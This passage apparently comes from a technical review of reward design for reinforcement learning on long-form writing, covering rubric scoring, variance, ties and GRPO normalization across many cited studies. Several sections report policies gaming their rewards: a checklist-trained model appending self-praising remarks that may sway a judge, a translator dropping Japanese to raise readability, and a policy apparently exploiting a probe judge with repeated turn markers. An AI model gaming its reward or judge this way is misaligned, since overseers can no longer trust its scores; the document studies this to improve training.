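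Flattening the highest scores conflicts with the advice in *Chasing the Tail* to separate excellent responses from good ones. Under the sigmoid, a rise from 0 to 2 points above the reference adds 0.38 to the reward, while a rise from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. This is sensible if the reward model cannot reliably tell such responses apart, but if it can, the sigmoid weakens a useful training signal. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each response. A developer can instead use a cautious estimate from the lower part of that range, which reduces high scores mainly where the model is uncertain.

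## How the scoring method shapes the distribution

Before training, a developer chooses the criteria, how the judge scores each one, and the formula that combines the results. These choices partly determine the spread, ties and outliers in a group of scores. Two developers who agree on what makes a good story can therefore end up with very different reward distributions.

### Continuous scores, checklists and flaw penalties

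In an appendix to *EvoRS*, Li and colleagues set out the most common scoring methods and compare them on the same responses. A continuous scorer rates each of K criteria from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

reward = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K

A checklist uses the same formula, but each s_k can only be 0 or 1, or sometimes 0.5 for partial credit. A flaw penalty starts from a full score and subtracts something for every flaw the judge finds:

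reward = 1 − λ × (α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + …), cut off at 0 and 1

Here v_j is the severity of a flaw, α_j is the weight of that kind of flaw, and λ sets how strict the penalty is overall.

A five-item checklist without partial credit can produce only six different scores, so two stories either tie or differ by at least 0.2. A flaw penalty gives every flawless story a 1, even a dull one, and can lower a badly flawed story to 0, so scores cluster at the top with a tail of low scores. With continuous scoring, judges often give different stories nearly the same score, even though the scale allows any two to differ.

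For factual reports, another method splits a response into claims and scores it by the share that the sources support. The number of claims depends on the response, so padding it with supported claims can raise the score. A response with one unsupported claim scores 0.90 if it makes 10 claims and 0.98 if it makes 50.

Li and colleagues scored a writing model's responses before reinforcement learning with two of these methods:

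| | Continuous | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.645 | 0.878 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Zero-variance groups | 50.0% | 18.8% |

The checklist had about four times the spread and a smaller share of zero-variance groups, although its mean alone might lead a developer to expect less room to separate responses.

The methods also give low scores to different texts. Li and colleagues sorted some of the responses into five types, with 20 examples of each. The table shows three of these types. A dash means the score appears only in a chart.

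| Type of response | Continuous | Checklist | Flaw penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content or broken constraints | – | 0.717 | – |
| Fabricated authority | 0.709 | 0.958 | 0.423 |
| Leftover template or planning text | – | 0.942 | 0.513 |

Texts with fabricated authority did well on the checklist, presumably because they contained everything on it. Their continuous score was also slightly above the average for the full set of 128 responses. Only the flaw penalty put them far down the scale. The checklist was much better at catching missing content.

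The samples are small, and a difference between types does not prove that a method can separate an honest response from a fabricated one for the same prompt. Still, the results support Li and colleagues' suggestion to combine methods, for example by using a checklist for basic requirements and continuous scores to rank the responses that meet them.

### Criteria written for one prompt

A developer can also change the criteria while keeping the same scoring method. Li and colleagues applied continuous scoring to the 128 responses twice, once with general writing criteria and once with criteria written for each prompt.

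| | General criteria | Prompt-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.687 | 0.678 |
| Standard deviation, all responses | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Range within a prompt | 0.064 | 0.093 |

The mean score barely changed, but the variance within a prompt roughly doubled, and its share of the total variance rose from about 18% to 25%. This is probably because most competent stories satisfy a general criterion such as "has a clear structure", while fewer satisfy a specific one such as "the final twist follows from the couple's poverty".

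The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.825, but this is weak evidence that they order responses to the same prompt similarly, because most of the variance is between prompts. Li and colleagues did not check the new distinctions against a reference judgment here, so some of the extra spread could be error.

### What averaging does to the spread

Continuous scorers and checklists both average several criteria, and averaging reduces the spread. Let X_1 to X_K be the scores of one response on K criteria, with weights β_1 to β_K that add up to 1. The reward is R = β_1 X_1 + … + β_K X_K. Its deviation from its mean is the weighted sum of the criteria's deviations, and the average square of that sum is

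Var(R) = Σ β_k² Var(X_k) + 2 Σ β_i β_j Cov(X_i, X_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of criteria. Suppose that every weight is 1/K, every criterion has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The first part is then K × σ²/K², or σ²/K. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each adds 2ρσ²/K². Therefore

Var(R) = σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the criteria are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and averaging divides the variance by K. A yes-or-no criterion that half of the responses pass has a variance of 0.25, so the average of ten independent criteria has a variance of 0.025. If the correlation between criteria is 0.3, the variance is 0.0925. As K grows, the variance approaches ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single criterion, because averaging preserves the differences between responses that the criteria share and averages out those specific to one criterion.

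The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent errors with variance τ² on each criterion produce an error variance of τ² × Σ β_k² in the reward. This equals τ²/K when all K criteria have equal weight. When the weights differ, 1/Σ β_k² replaces K as the effective number of criteria. For example, a rubric with one criterion worth 5 points and five worth 1 point each has six criteria, but the effective number is only about 3.3. Errors that affect every criterion in the same way, such as a judge's preference for ornate prose, do not average out.

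Averaging scores across criteria makes the reward more reliable if the criteria all partly measure the same quality, because the average keeps that shared part while the independent noise shrinks. If the real differences between responses are as independent across criteria as the scoring errors, both shrink by the same factor and the reward is no more reliable than before. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group, so the smaller spread does no harm by itself.

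### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) regard the loss of variance as a reason not to combine criteria into one score. They sampled 16 responses from Qwen3-4B for each of the 5,000 prompts in HealthBench and had Qwen3-32B judge them. They then compared the full rubric score with scores based on one class of criteria.

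| Score | Average variance within a prompt |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

If the five classes were independent and had equal weights, the full score would have a variance of about 0.04. The measured variance is 0.10, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.4 between classes. This estimate ignores differences in weights between prompts.

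The variances are surprisingly high. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance much above 0.25, so an average of 0.20 would require most groups to be split almost evenly between very high and very low scores. The differences between rows are more informative than the absolute values.

Lan and colleagues' proof that the full score always has less variance than any single class assumes that all classes have equal variance. If the variances differ, the full score can have more variance than one of its classes. For example, the average of two independent classes with variances of 0.20 and 0.01 has a variance of 0.0525.

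Their alternative trains on one class at a time and switches classes after each pass through the data. All scores below are on held-out HealthBench prompts.

| Policy | Full rubric score | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are consistent, but higher variance is a doubtful explanation because Lan and colleagues train with GRPO, which cancels any difference in scale. A more plausible reason is that a policy can't make up for inaccuracy with completeness while only accuracy counts.

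The order of the classes also affects the score. When Lan and colleagues tested every class on 30% of the data before choosing the next one, the score for Qwen3-4B rose from 0.712 to 0.746. The search still used each class three times in 15 stages, so only the order changed. Training on one class is also faster, at 120 seconds per step instead of 260 for Qwen3-4B, because the judge processes fewer criteria.

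### Rewards from item response theory

A developer can keep the whole rubric and change how the verdicts combine. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a response as the student and each criterion as a question. A response of quality z passes criterion j with probability

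Φ(a_j × (z − b_j))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a_j determines how steeply the chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the judge's verdicts update it during training.

The reward is the value of z that best fits both the verdicts on a response and a prior assumption that quality follows a normal distribution centered on zero. A verdict has more influence if its criterion has high discrimination or if the verdict is surprising, such as a pass on a hard criterion or a failure on an easy one.

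For example, suppose two criteria are worth equal points, each has a discrimination of 1, their difficulties are 0 and 2, and the prior variance is 1. A story that passes only the harder criterion gets a reward of 0.62, and one that passes only the easier criterion gets 0.43. Under plain rubric points, the two stories would tie. The method doesn't break every tie, though. If the difficulties are −1 and 1, both stories get a reward of 0, because passing the hard criterion and failing the easy one are equally surprising.

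Yazdani and colleagues compared these rewards with plain points on four datasets and three policies. Differences between responses to the same prompt made up a larger share of the total variance in all 12 combinations, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2, and there were 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs. For two of the datasets they also varied the group size:

| | Groups of 2 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
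| Medical: tie rate, plain points | 5.6% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Medical: tie rate, item response | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Science: tie rate, plain points | 21.0% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Science: tie rate, item response | 19.5% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Medical: within-prompt share, plain points | 9.2% | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical: within-prompt share, item response | 10.3% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| Science: within-prompt share, plain points | 10.1% | 17.6% | 19.8% |
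| Science: within-prompt share, item response | 13.8% | 24.1% | 27.1% |

The tie rate hardly depends on group size because it describes pairs of rollouts. Larger groups only make it less likely that every rollout in a group ties. The within-prompt share of the variance rises with group size, mostly because measuring spread around a group's own mean captures, on average, only (G − 1)/G of the true within-prompt variance, where G is the group size. In groups of two, this is half.

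Plain points produce little spread partly because between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for all rollouts in a group.

Yazdani and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B with groups of eight, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the share of available rubric points that the policies earned, averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward | Points earned |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 70.0% |
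| DIVA, which weights criteria by their variance across responses | 73.1% |
| Plain rubric points | 73.8% |
| Item response, difficulty from pass rates, equal discrimination | 73.8–73.9% |
| POW3R, which adjusts the points by how much verdicts differ across rollouts | 74.7% |
| Item response, network fixed during training | 75.2% |
| Item response, network updated during training | 75.5% |

Policies trained with three other rewards scored higher on plain points, the measure reported in the table, than the policy trained on plain points directly. Giving more weight to criteria with more variance did not reliably help, since DIVA finished below plain points and POW3R finished above. The item-response formula gained almost nothing when its difficulties came from observed pass rates and every criterion had the same discrimination, so most of its advantage seems to come from the network's estimates.

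Each result comes from a single training run, and the gain did not carry over to the other two policies. Compared with plain points, the item-response reward lowered the share of criteria satisfied by 0.2 percentage points on Qwen3.5-2B and raised it by 0.1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also made responses 11% to 48% shorter across all three policies, which could be a drawback for long-form writing.

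The method assumes that all criteria measure the same quality. This assumption is reasonable for a medical answer but less so for a story, where a faster plot may leave less room for description. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that using several quality scales could handle such trade-offs.

### The reward with the widest spread steers the update

Writing projects often add rewards of different kinds, such as a quality score and a length score, as *ACE-RL* does. Equal weights do not give them equal influence. Suppose four stories receive these scores:

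| Story | Quality | Length | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Average of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1.32 | −0.36 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.9 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.3 | 1.04 | −1.47 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.75 | −0.19 |

The quality scores have a higher mean than the length scores (0.76 against 0.65) but a much smaller standard deviation (0.045 against 0.26). GRPO on the sum therefore makes the worst-written story, D, more likely and the best-written one, A, less likely. Normalizing quality and length separately before averaging them, as in the last column, reverses both effects.

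*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that, when uncorrelated rewards are summed and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the standard deviation of their sum is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on the policy.

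Ichihara and colleagues demonstrated the problem in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When they normalized each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, this figure rose to 68.8%.

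Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave only 42.6%. This changes the size of the whole update but not the balance between the rewards, which is already set when they are summed.

### Separate normalization in practice

*LongWriter-Zero* applied separate normalization to long-form writing. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens with three rewards:

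- A reward model trained on human preferences scores the quality of the writing.
- A length reward is 1 within a target range and falls in proportion outside it. If the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, a text of 1,350 words gets 0.5.
- A format reward checks that the response has one planning section and one answer, and penalizes repetition. Without it, the policy could reach the target length with near-identical paragraphs.

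Wu and colleagues rescale each of the three rewards within its group to the range from −1 to 1, compute an advantage for each reward, and average the three advantages. If the advantages follow the GRPO formula, the rescaling has no effect, and the balance between the rewards comes from computing their advantages separately.

The length and format rewards together have two-thirds of the weight. But once all the stories in a group have a suitable length and format, each of these rewards is the same for every story, so only quality affects which stories become more likely.

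The final model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. Wu and colleagues did not train a version on the plain sum, so the benefit of separate normalization is unknown. Other parts of the method clearly contributed a lot. On Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing tasks, the model's Elo rating (a measure of relative strength based on pairwise wins) fell from 1,447 to 1,221 without extra pretraining on books and reports, and to 668 with neither that pretraining nor the planning section.

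In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward within the group, add the results, and normalize again over the whole batch so that the updates do not grow with the number of rewards. They argue that GRPO loses distinctions between rollouts. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two rollouts, one of which fails both tests. GRPO gives the other rollout the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, while GDPO gives it twice as much for passing both.

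They also argue that GDPO recovers a signal when total rewards tie. In their example, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. Each reward has nonzero advantages when normalized separately, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. Separate normalization can break such a tie only if the weights are unequal or there are more than two rewards.

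Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, and it consistently did better than GRPO applied to the sum of the rewards. It raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition benchmark, by up to 6.3 percentage points while keeping more responses short. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, uses GDPO instead of GRPO when a judge scores several test points. None of these tests involved stories or reports.

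Even when rewards are normalized, a policy may not follow the priorities a developer sets through their weights. Liu and colleagues found that a policy often concentrates on the easiest reward unless the others have much larger weights. They recommend making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. For example, a story would earn points for length only if its quality score reached a threshold.

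Separate normalization also has the drawback of giving a reward with trivial score differences as much influence as one with large differences, even if the trivial differences are only judge noise. If one story in eight fails a format check, its format advantage is −2.65, no matter how minor the mistake is.

### Pushing constraint violations below the average

Some requirements should be met no matter how good the writing is. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan limited to 15 words. A slogan that exceeds the limit scores 9.0 for writing and one that meets it scores 8.9, so a reward based only on quality would rank the wrong slogan higher.

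Their method, developed at Tencent, combines a writing reward model with a verifier that reports whether a response meets all the constraints. It subtracts a penalty δ from every response that fails and chooses δ so that even the best of these ends up at least γ below the group's new average. Let n be the number of responses, k the number that fail, S the sum of the original rewards, and r the highest reward among the failures. The new average is (S − kδ)/n, so the condition is

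r − δ ≤ (S − kδ)/n − γ

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (n × r + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Suppose three stories score 9, 8 and 2, the second breaks a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty δ is then (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, which lowers the second story's score to 4 and the average to 5. The second story's GRPO advantage falls from 0.54 to −0.34. The third story meets the constraints but still has a negative advantage because it is badly written.

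The penalty can become very large when most responses fail. For example, if seven of eight stories break a constraint, with an average reward of 7, a top score of 8 among the failures and γ = 1, the penalty is 16. The one compliant story gets an advantage close to the maximum of 2.65 even if it is mediocre, and the other seven get nearly equal advantages.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. WriteEval and WritingBench both test writing quality, but WriteEval measures it by win rate against strong reference texts. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

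| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

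(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the WritingBench score of the quality-only model.)

Training on writing quality alone raised both writing scores but lowered both instruction-following scores. Training on constraints alone lowered both writing scores, raised the ComplexBench score and slightly lowered the IFEval score. The equal average puts both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but a pass-or-fail score tends to vary much more within a group than a quality score. This may explain why the equal average did worse on WriteEval than the quality reward alone. Liao and colleagues did not test normalizing the two rewards separately, so it is unclear whether the adaptive penalty is better than that simpler remedy.

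The last two rows differ only in filtering. The full method discards groups in which all rewards are very high, all are very low, or every response breaks a constraint, and samples new prompts to replace them. On WritingBench, the penalty raised the score by 0.21 over the equal average, and filtering added another 0.59. Replacing groups that gave the policy little training signal therefore contributed more of the gain on that benchmark than the new way of combining the two rewards.

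## Do rewards with more spread train better long-form writers?

In *ACE-RL*, Chen and colleagues argue that checklists train better writers partly because they spread scores within a group more than a judge's overall score does. Their checklist-trained policies wrote better, but the checklist also differed from the overall score in several other ways. Two studies of shorter scientific and medical answers offer closer comparisons, and in both, some of the best policies came from rewards with less spread or more ties.

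### The two rewards in ACE-RL

Chen and colleagues started from WildChat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B to pick out the requests that needed a long response, set a target length for each and write the checklists. The result was 32,000 instructions. During training, the much smaller Qwen3-8B marked the checklist items.

The average checklist mark and the length reward count equally. If δ is the difference between the actual and target lengths, as a share of the target, then

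length reward = 1 if δ ≤ 0.2, and exp(−0.5 × (δ − 0.2)) otherwise

A story with a target of 3,000 words gets the full length reward if it has between 2,400 and 3,600 words. At 1,500 words, its length reward is 0.86, which lowers the total reward by only 0.07. Moving one item on a five-item checklist from "not met" to "fully met" raises the total by 0.1. Differences within a group therefore come mainly from the checklist once responses are roughly the right length.

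For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the same policies on an overall quality score, also from Qwen3-8B. They adapted the judge's instructions from *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge compared each response with a reference response. They removed the comparison, so their judge scored each response alone. Judges in *Long-form RewardBench* did much worse when they scored texts separately, so this score may be a weak version of the competing method.

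The overall score had a substantially lower standard deviation within groups than the checklist score, although Chen and colleagues chart this without giving exact values. They conclude that a judge applying general standards such as coherence and relevance cannot tell apart responses of different quality.

However, their GRPO formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of the spread. A wider spread could help only if it came with fewer ties, a more accurate ranking or more informative spacing between scores. The chart of standard deviations does not show which of these the checklist provided.

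### The checklist's lead for different policies

The checklist produced the better policy in all five cases. The first three columns of numbers are WritingBench scores out of 100. The last column shows the checklist's lead on Arena-Write, in percentage points of win rate against six strong models.

| Policy | Before training | Overall score | Checklist | Lead on WritingBench | Lead on Arena-Write |
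|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | 61.25 | 75.68 | 14.43 | 17.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.07 | 70.34 | 77.52 | 7.18 | 9.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.04 | 70.28 | 78.57 | 8.29 | 14.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.30 | 76.07 | 79.88 | 3.81 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.43 | 79.65 | 82.56 | 2.91 | 7.56 |

Using the overall score as the reward still improved every policy. It also gave the three Qwen2.5 models higher scores than supervised training on long example texts did (51.25, 56.31 and 62.11).

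On WritingBench, the checklist's lead over the overall score narrows as the policy's starting score rises. Model size alone does not explain this, since the lead for Qwen3-1.7B is less than half the lead for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen3 models in the table reason before they write, and they started from higher scores. Policies that start higher also improve less under either reward. Training with the overall score produced between 54% and 71% of the checklist's gain, with the lowest share for the weakest policy and the highest for the strongest. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from smaller gains under both rewards.

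The results on Arena-Write are less regular, with a larger lead for Qwen3-4B than for Qwen3-1.7B. Each win rate comes from 600 comparisons over only 100 writing tasks, so a lead of a few points could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also had people compare responses from Qwen3-4B, and these raters preferred the checklist-trained version to both the original model and the version trained on overall scores.

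For every policy, the checklist's lead was smaller in WritingBench's literature and art category than overall, though usually by less than a point. The lead in that category ranged from 2.22 points for Qwen3-4B to 14.21 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the suspicion that checklists measure the quality of a story less well than that of a report.

### A small judge with a good checklist

Chen and colleagues repeated the training of two policies with a smaller judge, Qwen3-4B. The table again shows WritingBench scores.

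| Policy | Judge | Overall score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | 59.57 | 71.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-8B | 61.25 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 78.16 | 81.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 79.65 | 82.56 |

For both policies, the 4-billion-parameter judge with a checklist did better than the 8-billion-parameter judge without one. Doubling the judge's size added 0.8 to 4.4 points, while switching to a checklist added 2.9 to 14.4.

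In the third row, Qwen3-4B learned from the verdicts of a judge of its own size and family. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that models could improve themselves without a larger judge. But a model about 30 times the size of Qwen3-8B had written the checklists, so the small judge only had to check points the large model had chosen. The judge giving overall scores had no checklist to work from. Some of the checklist's lead may therefore reflect the large model's knowledge of what a good response should contain.

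### Other differences between the two rewards

The length reward could also have caused the checklist's lead. Chen and colleagues say that the overall-score runs used the same judge model with an adapted prompt, but they do not say whether those runs also included the length reward. WritingBench gives indirect evidence because it separately scores how well responses meet length requirements. If the length reward explained most of the checklist's lead, the lead should be largest on that score. For four of the five policies, the lead on length was smaller than the overall lead (for example, 13.24 points against 14.43 for Qwen2.5-1.5B). Qwen3-4B was the exception, with a lead of 4.68 points on length and 2.91 overall. The length reward is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but it could account for some of the lead where the lead is smallest.

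Both benchmarks also resemble the checklist reward. WritingBench scores each response against criteria written for that prompt, as the checklist does. The judge for Arena-Write is Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model that wrote the checklists. A policy could do well on these tests by learning what this kind of evaluation favors.

Two sample responses from the checklist-trained Qwen2.5-7B illustrate the risk. The first answers a request for a logically consistent mystery plot in the style of the novelist Keigo Higashino, and it ends with a note calling the plot "both logically consistent and emotionally engaging". The second answers a request for a company introduction of about 600 words, and it ends by explaining how efficiently it has presented the company. Such remarks add nothing for a reader but might lead a judge to mark an item as met. Two examples are not enough to show whether the checklist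 caused this habit.

ACE-RL is therefore good evidence that checklists written by a strong model can train better writers than an overall score from a small judge can, but much weaker evidence that the wider spread of rewards caused the improvement.

### Ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They kept the criteria and the judge the same and changed only whether the judge gave each criterion a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with GRPO, in separate runs for medicine and science, using eight responses per question and either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies. Each cell below shows the average test score with true-or-false verdicts, followed by the score with ratings.

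| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 / 0.139 | 0.266 / 0.255 | 0.371 / 0.400 | 0.302 / 0.333 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 / 0.164 | 0.280 / 0.285 | 0.383 / 0.402 | 0.334 / 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 / 0.252 | 0.313 / 0.315 | 0.558 / 0.555 | 0.516 / 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 / 0.269 | 0.321 / 0.326 | 0.557 / 0.589 | 0.522 / 0.520 |

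Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the two kinds of verdict were equally good, ratings would win at least that many about 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings won seven of eight, which is stronger evidence, but those eight results are not independent because the medical test sets share trained policies, as do the scientific ones.

Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Only five exceed the sum of the two standard deviations across runs, and four of those favor ratings. In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, ratings did better in three of four comparisons, but those figures are the best scores from any checkpoint, which makes them less reliable.

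With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs in a group had equal rewards. Ratings lowered this tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the share of zero-variance groups in seven. But only 3% to 8% of groups had zero variance to begin with, so ratings could restore a signal to few groups. The potential gain may be larger in writing, since zero-variance groups were more common in *EvoRS*.

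Accuracy does not explain the results. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings matched the reference judgments less often in all four settings, yet they usually produced better policies. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, however. A true-or-false verdict is marked right or wrong against the majority vote of three strong models, while a rating loses 0.1 for every point it differs from the average of those models' ratings. A judge that gives 7 where the reference is 10 therefore loses 0.3, although its true-or-false verdict might have been correct.

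The stronger judge trained the better policy in 15 of 16 comparisons. Its average advantage was 0.019 with ratings and 0.011 with true-or-false verdicts. Finer grading may therefore help most when the judge can make fine distinctions.

### When more ties did no harm

Zhang and colleagues also varied how the judge produced its true-or-false verdicts. By default, it marked one criterion at a time and wrote an explanation before the verdict. In other runs, it wrote the explanation after the verdict, gave no explanation, or marked all the criteria in one call.

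Some of these changes greatly increased the share of zero-variance groups, measured over the first 80 steps of one run. The table shows the three largest increases and the corresponding test scores. The medical scores are for HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and the scientific scores are for ResearchQA and RaR-Science.

| Change | Policy and judge | Subject | Zero-variance groups | First test set | Second test set |
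|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 6.2% → 38.8% | 0.261 → 0.262 | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | Science | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B | Science | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.306 |

In the first row, more than a third of the groups gave the policy no signal, but its test scores did not fall. The remaining groups may have been enough for it to learn what it could in that run.

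In the other two rows, three of the four scores fell. Ties may have contributed, but marking all the criteria together also made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings and made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient. ACE-RL also prompts Qwen3-8B to mark the whole checklist in one call, so its checklist scores may contain more ties than they would with separate calls.

The clearest evidence against judging a reward by its ties comes from having the judge give its verdict first and its explanation second. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, this order increased both the tie rate and the share of zero-variance groups in all four combinations of policy and subject, but it also raised the average score in all eight test comparisons. For example, the share of zero-variance groups for Qwen2.5-1.5B in medicine rose from 7.3% to 12.6%, while its HealthBench score rose from 0.140 to 0.153.

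Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then give a matching verdict. Giving the verdict first avoids that problem. If they are right, better verdicts more than made up for the additional ties.

### Scores from a judge's internal states

Judges can also produce finer scores without writing a rating. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to get a verdict on one criterion from a Qwen3 model:

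- The model writes a yes-or-no verdict.
- The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The difference between the log-probabilities, passed through the logistic function σ, becomes a score between 0 and 1.
- A probe reads the model's internal state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt. The probe is a small linear classifier trained on verdicts from GPT-4o, and it outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion.

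The reward is the weighted average of the verdicts or probabilities. Two responses that pass the same criteria always tie when the verdicts are yes-or-no, but can receive different scores when probabilities are used. Some ties can still occur with probabilities. In tests on pairs of responses to which GPT-4o had given different scores, the probe for the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced no exact ties on scientific answers but 287 on a more general set of prompts.

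A continuous scale does not by itself improve the judgments. Xie and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-4o using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passed and failed criteria. On scientific answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 with written verdicts, 0.449 with word probabilities and 0.835 with a probe of its internal state. Its written verdicts wrongly passed 33.7% of all criteria, compared with 6.7% for the probe. The internal state therefore contained useful information about the response that the model's answers did not reflect.

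The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on scientific questions, changing only the reward judge. Each group had four responses of at most 1,536 tokens. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 new questions. The spread column shows the average standard deviation within groups at the end of training, reported for three of the judges.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Spread within groups | Policy's score | 95% interval |
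|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | – | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | – | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

(The agreement figures come from probes trained on more responses than the ones used as rewards.)

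The most accurate judge, the 8-billion-parameter model with a probe, trained the worst policy. Its scores had almost no spread, and all four responses in every sampled group scored above 0.95. Xie and colleagues suggest that this left GRPO with little information about which responses were better.

The low spread may instead be a result of reward hacking. The researchers measured it at the end of training, after the policy had adapted its responses to the probe. One response from this policy repeats text that normally marks the start of an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it zero. The policy may have found responses that the probe overrated, which would lower quality and push every score towards 1. The sample is also small, with eight groups per judge.

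GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the tiny spread would not necessarily have weakened the updates. But the updates would have depended on reward differences of around a thousandth of a point, which may have had little to do with quality.

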